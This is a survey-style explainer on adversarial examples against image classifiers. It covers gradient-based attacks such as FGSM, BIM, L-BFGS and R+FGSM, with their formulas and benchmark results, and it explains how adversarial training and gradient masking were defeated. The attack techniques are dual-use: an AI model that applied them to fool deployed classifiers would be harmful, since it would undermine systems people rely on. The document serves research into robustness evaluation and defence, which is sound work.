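# Single-step, multi-stage, optimisation-based and approximation attacks on image classifiers, and the defences they broke

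## Images, classifiers and the four kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A classifier might label a photograph "airliner" when it still plainly shows a pig. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. Researchers demonstrated them against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to produce adversarial examples by gradient-based optimisation, one of them against deep neural networks for image classification. Images have remained the main testing ground, partly because pixel values vary continuously, which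 suits methods that follow a gradient.

### From pixels to a loss

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 and write the whole list as a vector x. Most experiments in the field use three collections of labelled images, whose sizes Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*:

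- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so x has 784 entries.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, so x has 3,072 entries.
- ImageNet has about 14 million photographs, and most papers use a competition subset of 1.2 million in 1,000 classes.

The datasets differ a good deal in difficulty. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used standard, undefended networks that correctly labelled 99.3% of images in MNIST, 95% in CIFAR-10 and 78% in ImageNet. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore fail on harder datasets.

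The classifier is a function that passes x through a series of layers. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A formula named the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the image gets the first label.

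Training the network requires a single number for how wrong it is on an image x with true label y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y, which is near zero when the true class has a probability near 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. If the first class is the true one, the loss in the example is 0.42. If an attacker alters the image so that the logits become 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the probability of the true class falls to 0.37, that of the second class rises to 0.50, and the loss rises to 0.99. The network now predicts the second class.

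To find which pixels to alter, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(x, y). For each pixel value in x, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases slightly. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, starting from the loss. Training also uses backpropagation, but it keeps the image fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as effectively "undoing training".

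The gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computed it, so a large step can land where the slope is quite different. It also exists only if every operation between the pixels and the loss is differentiable. A defence that rounds pixel values, for example, violates this condition.

### Measuring the change

Nobody has a good formula for what the human eye notices, so researchers instead use norms to define a "slight" change to an image, as Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*. A norm measures the length of a vector, in this case the perturbation δ, which is the altered image minus the original.

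If four pixels of a greyscale image change from 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.23, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.90, the perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0).

- The L0 norm counts the altered pixels: 2.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value: 0.04.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest value the perturbation's chosen norm may take. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the original 0 to 255 scale. The perturbation above exceeds this budget because it changes one pixel by 0.04, but it is well within an L2 budget of 0.5.

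Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 makes a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74. Far smaller changes are often enough against a network with no defence. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reached chosen wrong labels on CIFAR-10 every time with an average L2 norm of 0.33, or, with a different attack, by altering 13 of the 1,024 pixels. The scale of such figures can differ between papers. Athalye and colleagues, for instance, report L2 changes as a root mean square, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10 that divisor is about 55, so 0.33 becomes roughly 0.006.

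Small norms are a contested convention. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that in many applications no person looks at the input, so a criminal has little reason to keep the change invisible, and that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could simply remove the sign. Evidence from real attacks supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without using optimisation. The argument for norms is that they turn a vague question about robustness into one with a definite answer. If a classifier fails when no pixel has moved by more than 8/255, it is hard to argue that it has learned what a person sees in the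 picture.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Anyone who claims that a classifier is robust also has to specify the attacker's knowledge, goal and permitted changes, which security researchers call the threat model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, its weights and any defence around it. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how it draws them but not the result of a particular draw. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be the probabilities for all classes or only the final label. The attacker can send many queries and learn from the answers, or can build a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Most outsiders have something closer to black-box access, but evaluators prefer white-box attacks because they are a harder test,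 and a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its details leak.

Researchers define "grey-box" differently. Machado and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence. Zhang and colleagues use it for anyone who can query the model, and keep "black-box" for attackers who rely on transfer alone.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label and a targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen one, so switching between them takes only a small change to the objective. Targeted attacks are harder, and some targets are harder than others. In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 experiments, the average L2 norm of the perturbation was 0.17 for the easiest wrong class and 0.51 for the hardest. An untargeted success may mean little on ImageNet, which has many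 near-identical classes. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman, and they used random targets on ImageNet for this reason. For a defender, resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim because it covers every wrong label.

### Two ways to pose the problem

With these pieces the attacker's task becomes a mathematical problem, and there are two common ways to write it. The fixed-budget form asks for the most damaging change of a permitted size:

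maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The smallest-change form asks how little is enough:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y

In both, x + δ must remain a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

The fixed-budget form gives a single number, robust accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The smallest-change form gives a distance for each image, and these distances determine robust accuracy at every budget. If five correctly classified images have smallest changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 0.7.

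Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for a large network, because the loss is not convex. It has many separate peaks, and an uphill climb may end on a low one. The fixed-budget form has the further weakness that the loss, which stands in for what the attacker wants, can rise without changing the label. While the true class has a probability above one half (a cross-entropy loss below 0.69), no other class can overtake it.

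Papers also report attack success rates, which depend on which images are counted. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines the rate as the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. If a classifier is 95% accurate on clean images and an attack succeeds on 40% of those it had labelled correctly, its robust accuracy is 57%, not 60%, because the images it misclassified before the attack also count as errors.

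### Four kinds of attack

A single-step attack computes the gradient once and uses the whole budget in one step. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes very little computation, but it relies on the gradient at the original image still holding at the edge of the budget.

Multi-step attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the image back whenever it leaves the budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) work this way. Researchers use the wider term "multi-stage" for these attacks and for sequences of different procedures, such as a random jump followed by a gradient step, fresh starts from several points, or several attacks in a row on the same image.

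In an optimisation-based attack, a general-purpose numerical optimiser minimises the sum of two terms, one for the size of the change to the image and one for misclassification. A constant sets the balance between them, and the attacker searches for a good value. L-BFGS, named after its optimiser, was the earliest such attack on deep networks, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is its best-known successor. These attacks are slow, but the changes they find tend to be small.

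Approximation attacks use an estimate in place of a gradient that is missing, misleading or random. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth function, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over a defence's random choices. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone.

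There is no standard classification of these attacks. An early scheme in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), which came before BPDA and SPSA, divided them into optimisation-based, single-step and iterative attacks. Zhang and colleagues classify PGD as iterative, Machado and colleagues as gradient-based, and Serban and colleagues as optimisation-based. Vassilev and colleagues classify even FGSM as optimisation-based, because it amounts to one iteration of gradient descent on the attacker's problem. Machado and colleagues put BPDA in a class for approximations, while Serban and colleagues group it with FGSM and BIM as an attack on sensitive features. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) instead divides attacks into those on pixels, on physical objects and on the internal representations of generative models.

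The four kinds overlap. PGD is a multi-stage attack, but it also solves an optimisation problem. BPDA, an approximation technique, only supplies a gradient, which PGD or another method must then use. A single attack can therefore take many steps, pursue a carefully chosen objective and rely on an estimated gradient. The division is most useful as a history, since each technique overcame an obstacle that had stopped a simpler one.

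### What success and failure establish

Suppose a defender runs PGD against a new classifier on CIFAR-10 and reports a robust accuracy of 60%. Anyone can confirm the errors on the other 40% of test images by running the classifier, which either mislabelled the original image or mislabels an altered version within the budget. Much less is known about the 60%. There may be no adversarial examples within the budget, or the attack may have missed them because it took too few steps, stopped at a poor local maximum of the loss, or followed a gradient that the defence had made useless. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on how long an attack took to converge, so failure after ten steps is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

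A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and further attacks can lower it but never raise it. Even an attack no stronger than those already tried can lower it. For example, if one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another on images 3 to 6, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%.

An attacker has less to prove than a defender. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, provided it stays within the threat model and budget the defender specified. The defender has to show that no such attack exists, including by methods not yet invented. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect", and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating defences.

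Formal verification applies the methods of software checking to a network and can prove that no change to an image within a given budget alters its label, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This gives a guarantee in the L2 norm for some test images, even on ImageNet, but lowers ordinary accuracy. True robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a proof and the share that has survived every attack so far.

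## The first attacks, on networks with no defence

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and described the first method for finding them in deep networks. The attack starts from a targeted version of the smallest-change problem, with a chosen wrong label l and a perturbation r:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to label(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

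An optimiser cannot work with the label condition directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss for the target label and moved it into the objective:

minimise c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c determines how heavily the optimiser penalises a large change. If c is too high, the image barely changes and the label stays correct, while a c that is too low changes the label with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attacker solves the problem for many values of c and keeps the closest image that receives the label l. Szegedy and colleagues described this as a search for the minimum c, which cannot be quite right, since a smaller c permits a larger change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner restated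 it as a search for the c that gives the adversarial image closest to the original.

For each c, the attack minimised the objective with box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates the objective's curvature from the last few gradients and so can choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The "box" is the limit on pixel values. Because a network's loss is not convex, L-BFGS finds a short perturbation, but not always the shortest.

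### Small changes that carry over to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a large convolutional network for ImageNet, classify randomly chosen photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value. On MNIST, average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, or L2 norms of about 1.6 and 1.8, reduced the accuracy of two small networks, both with two hidden layers, to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than 15 times as large, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%.

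They also tested the adversarial examples made for each MNIST classifier on the others, and many transferred. Some of the error rates overstate this effect. A heavily regularised linear classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the examples made for one of the small networks, but it already mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered images. The two small networks give a cleaner comparison because they made no errors on the unaltered images. Examples made for one fooled the other 6.6% of the time in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

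Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the MNIST training set into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and trained a third on the other. The networks had error rates of about 2% on unaltered test images. Adversarial examples made for the first network raised the error rate to 26.2% on the second and 5.9% on the third. When the researchers lengthened the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size caused an error rate below 3%. A minimum-distance attack stops just past one network's boundary, and another network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place. A longer step in the same direction often crosses both, so an attacker who relies on transfer has reason to accept a larger change.

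The other group to use gradients in 2013 came from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 paper with a later online preprint, used the fixed-budget form of the problem. Its algorithm takes repeated gradient steps to lower a classifier's score for "malicious" and projects the sample back whenever it moves beyond the permitted distance. The group made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

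Neural networks seemed much more robust in the PDF experiments because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. Later defences repeatedly seemed robust for the same reason. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that pulled the file towards known harmless samples. This gave the attack a usable gradient, and many more files evaded the networks.

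### One step along the sign of the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained their results by suggesting that adversarial examples might be extremely rare, yet scattered so densely, like the rational numbers among the reals, that one lies near almost every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can amplify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. These limits allow a tiny change to grow enormously as it passes through the network, but they do not show that it does.

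But their own measurements suggested that the networks' fragility did not require depth. A linear classifier with no hidden layers needed an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the small networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from the linear case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

A linear classifier computes a score w·x, where w holds one weight per pixel value. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of wᵢηᵢ over all pixel values. Under an L-infinity budget, the best choice is +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative:

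η = ε sign(w)

Every term in the sum is then positive, so the score rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, this is εmn.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, although each value contributes only a tiny fraction of that. With random signs, most of the contributions would cancel. If all weights had size 0.01, the typical shift would then be εm√n, or about 0.017. Choosing the right signs makes a perturbation of the same size √n times as effective, or about 55 times here, which is consistent with the weak effect of random noise.

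To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss as if it were linear around the image. The gradient then takes the place of the weights, and the attack becomes the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the network forwards once and backwards once. Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of each component, so a pixel value with a large gradient and one with a negligible gradient both move by ε. For a two-class linear model, this is the worst perturbation the budget allows. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of one such model, which classified digits as 3 or 7, from 1.6% to 99%.

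On the full MNIST test set with the same budget, FGSM caused an error rate of 99.9% in a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. It caused an error rate of 89.4% in a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1. The maxout networks assigned high confidence to their wrong labels, averaging 97.6% on MNIST and 96.6% on CIFAR-10.

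The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with 8/255 on raw pixels. On ImageNet, Goodfellow's team used ε = 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, gave to a photograph.

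### Speed against size

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) tested both attacks and their own method on the same networks. They measured the L2 norm of the perturbation as a share of the image's L2 norm, and timed the attacks on a laptop.

| Network | L-BFGS: size | L-BFGS: time | FGSM: size | FGSM: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 25% | over 4 s | 100% | 0.02 s |
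| Fully connected, MNIST | 12% | over 2 s | 39% | 0.01 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | over 7 s | 13% | 0.05 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | over 50 s | 12% | 0.18 s |

FGSM was at least 140 times faster, but its perturbations were three to five times as large. The size comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which limits perturbations in L-infinity and so changes even the pixels that hardly matter, increasing the L2 size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for each network, the smallest that fooled 90% of images, so the perturbations were larger than necessary for the easy ones. On some datasets, though, FGSM never reached a 100% error rate, however large ε was.

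L-BFGS is the better attack for finding how close the nearest adversarial example lies. In 2014 it took too much computation to generate adversarial examples by the million, for instance to train a network on them. The single-step attack was practical at that scale because it needs only one extra gradient per image.

### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of so crude an attack as evidence that networks are too linear. They also found that when they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This implies that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. Broad regions would also explain transfer, particularly if networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To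 test this, they gave adversarial examples for a maxout network to two simpler models. When a linear softmax classifier and the maxout network both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model that responds only near learned points.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the derivation leaves out the original score. The perturbation flips a linear classifier's decision only if the shift, εmn, exceeds the distance of that score from the threshold. A shift of 0.96 is enough if the distance is 0.5, but not if it is 50. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as images grow, the score grows with n too, so larger images are no easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from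 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. To reach the boundary, an attacker had to turn the whole right half grey, which a person would notice.

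In their account, natural images occupy a thin part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part but still tilt so that it passes close to the images in directions in which they hardly vary. The tilt does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so it does not show up in test results. Stronger regularisation reduces the tilt, which is consistent with earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues. As they increased the weight penalty on their linear classifiers, the average distortion needed to cause misclassification rose from 0.062 to 0.14, though test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

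Dimension may matter more for photographs than for enlarged digits, which contain no new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of neural networks at each size. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks, so the result supports the linear argument's prediction more than the argument itself.

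*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions and bends where two regions meet. The paper introduced an algorithm that finds every bend along a line, and applied it to lines from test images to their FGSM counterparts. If the linear explanation were literally true, these lines would have no bends. They crossed many regions, and more per unit of distance than lines in random directions did, with a median ratio of 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. A network with many slight bends could still be nearly linear, but the gradient along these lines differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average.

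This refutes the strict version of the explanation, but FGSM does not need a constant gradient. The total rise in the loss is the sum of the slopes along the step, which can be large even if the slopes vary widely. Curvature in the loss matters more for the strength of the attack. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, no attack could do better than a single step, and recomputing the gradient along the way would not help.

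Local linearity provably holds in untrained networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough when the weights are random. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to convolutional networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. In outline, they show that with high probability the output is at most a in absolute value, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign and the label flips. Training may destroy the near-constant gradient the proof relies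 on, and the measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that it often does.

Recent measurements support part of the original account. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which a boundary lies close to a CIFAR-10 image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and it varied smoothly between them. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad, continuous regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued. However, the boundary there is curved, more so in these directions than in random ones.

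Other researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in what networks learn. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the set of images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for natural images of a class. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy, but this does not establish which causes which.

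In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so a small change to one disturbs others. In toy models, they found that altering either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only whether altering robustness changed superposition. They say the field has reached no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples.

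## Training on single-step examples, and the attacks that got past it

If a network mislabels adversarial examples, an obvious remedy is to add such examples, with their correct labels, to its training data. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this in 2013 with the slow L-BFGS attack. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could produce new examples at every step of training. They minimised a mixed loss:

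½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), y)

Adversarial training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss on an image and the loss on its FGSM version. The two weights need not be equal, but Goodfellow's team used one half for each throughout. They recomputed the perturbation from the network's current parameters at each training step, so the network always trained against an attack on its latest version.

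On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered digits. A network trained instead on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples.

FGSM examples made for the undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made for that network itself. This was a little odd, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one working from a different network. The gap was small, and its significance only became clear three years later.

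### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They tested it against the basic iterative method (BIM), which they had introduced earlier that year. BIM starts from the original image and repeats a small FGSM step:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clipping rule returns every pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size α of 1. If the pixel has reached 108 and the gradient is still positive, the next step takes it to 109 and clipping brings it back to 108. If the gradient has changed sign, the pixel moves down to 107. FGSM cannot reverse a pixel's direction in this way, because it fixes every direction at the start. Kurakin and colleagues ran the attack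 for 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16.

In a variant, the attacker replaces the true label with the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL, and lowers the loss for that class:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y_LL)))

This iterative least-likely attack caused errors on more than 99% of ImageNet images, compared with 63% to 69% for FGSM. The attack also has a single-step version, with step size ε, which Kurakin and colleagues found gave better results in training than FGSM did.

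They trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, and replaced half the images in each batch of 32 with adversarial versions. Each adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as an unaltered one, so the adversarial half made up about 23% of the total weight. A network trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new value of up to 16 for each image. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16.

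| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single-step least-likely | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage from the single-step attack but gave no useful protection against the iterative ones. Even at ε = 2, the iterative least-likely attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 29.1%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but found no benefit.

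They found their transfer experiments somewhat reassuring. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, 56% to 58% of successful FGSM examples transferred, but only 13% to 15% of iterative least-likely examples did. An attacker without access to the network would therefore have to rely mostly on single-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

### Label leaking

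When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. It correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε.

FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation in a simple, predictable way, so a network trained on many such perturbations can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation itself. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

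The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the single-step least-likely attack, which does not use the true label. Accuracy was 77.3% on unaltered images and 72.0% to 73.4% on adversarial ones. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, too few to notice among its many errors.

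Kurakin and colleagues advised evaluators to replace the true label in FGSM with the network's prediction. Label leaking can make accuracy higher under attack than on unmodified images. In any evaluation, that result means the attack is defective, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

### How training can weaken the attack

Label leaking did not explain why the network resisted the single-step least-likely attack, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, looked for the reason in the training objective. Ideally, adversarial training would choose weights that minimise the average worst-case loss:

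minimise the average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Single-step training replaces this maximum with the loss at the one point the attack selects. That loss can be low either because the network is robust, with no damaging perturbation within the budget, or because the gradient at x points in a useless direction and the attack misses the damaging perturbations that exist. These cases cannot be told apart from the training loss alone. Tramèr and colleagues called the second case a degenerate minimum.

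They found evidence of it in Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not help an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF detectors the gradient had shrunk towards zero, but here it was longer on average than in the standard network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10. It reflected sharp local curvature around each image and was a poor guide to the loss further away.

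Training got the network used to one kind of perturbation, and it also made the single-step examples generated from the network weaker against other networks. These examples caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples made for the standard Inception v3.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small region around the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM. It has two stages:

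x′ = x + ρ sign(n), where n is random Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − ρ) sign(∇L(x′, y))

The two steps together stay within the budget, and the attack still computes only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues set ρ to ε/2.

An image with two pixel values shows why this works. Let a and b be the changes to the two values in units of ε, so each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss changes by h(a) + h(b). For changes of 0.2 or more in either direction, h(t) = t, so the best attack raises both values. For changes of up to 0.1, the slope is reversed and h(t) = −t. Straight lines join the two parts.

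The gradient at the image is (−1, −1), so FGSM moves to (−1, −1), where the loss is 2 lower. R+FGSM first jumps to one of the four points (±0.5, ±0.5). All four lie outside the reversed region, so the gradient there is (1, 1), and a step of 0.5 leads to (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). The loss rises by 2, 1, 1 or 0, which is 1 on average. The attack wastes part of its budget when it jumps the wrong way, but it avoids the reversed gradient at the image. An attack with two gradient steps of 0.5 would do worse here, because it would move to (−0.5, −0.5) and then back to the original image.

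Tramèr and colleagues measured error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256 for Inception v3 and the larger Inception ResNet v2. All the attacks in the table target the least likely class.

| Attack | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, standard | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| Single step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
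| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On both standard networks, the white-box single-step attack was stronger than the transferred one, as expected. On both adversarially trained networks, single-step examples made for an ordinary network caused more errors than those made with full access, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The odd MNIST result from 2014 had shown the same pattern on a small scale. Kurakin's hope that an adversarially trained network would resist attackers without access to it was therefore mistaken.

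The random step raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. It was more effective than two gradient steps, so this network's gradient at the original image was a less useful direction than a random one. The random step also made the attack more effective against the standard networks, but the resulting examples were less likely to transfer.

An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples was more than 90% accurate under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

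### Examples borrowed from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the degenerate minimum exists because the weights being trained also determine the strength of the attack. Their solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the examples from other trained networks whose weights stay fixed. The source alternates from batch to batch between these networks and the one being trained. Training cannot weaken an example from a fixed network, so the only way to reduce the loss on it is to classify it correctly.

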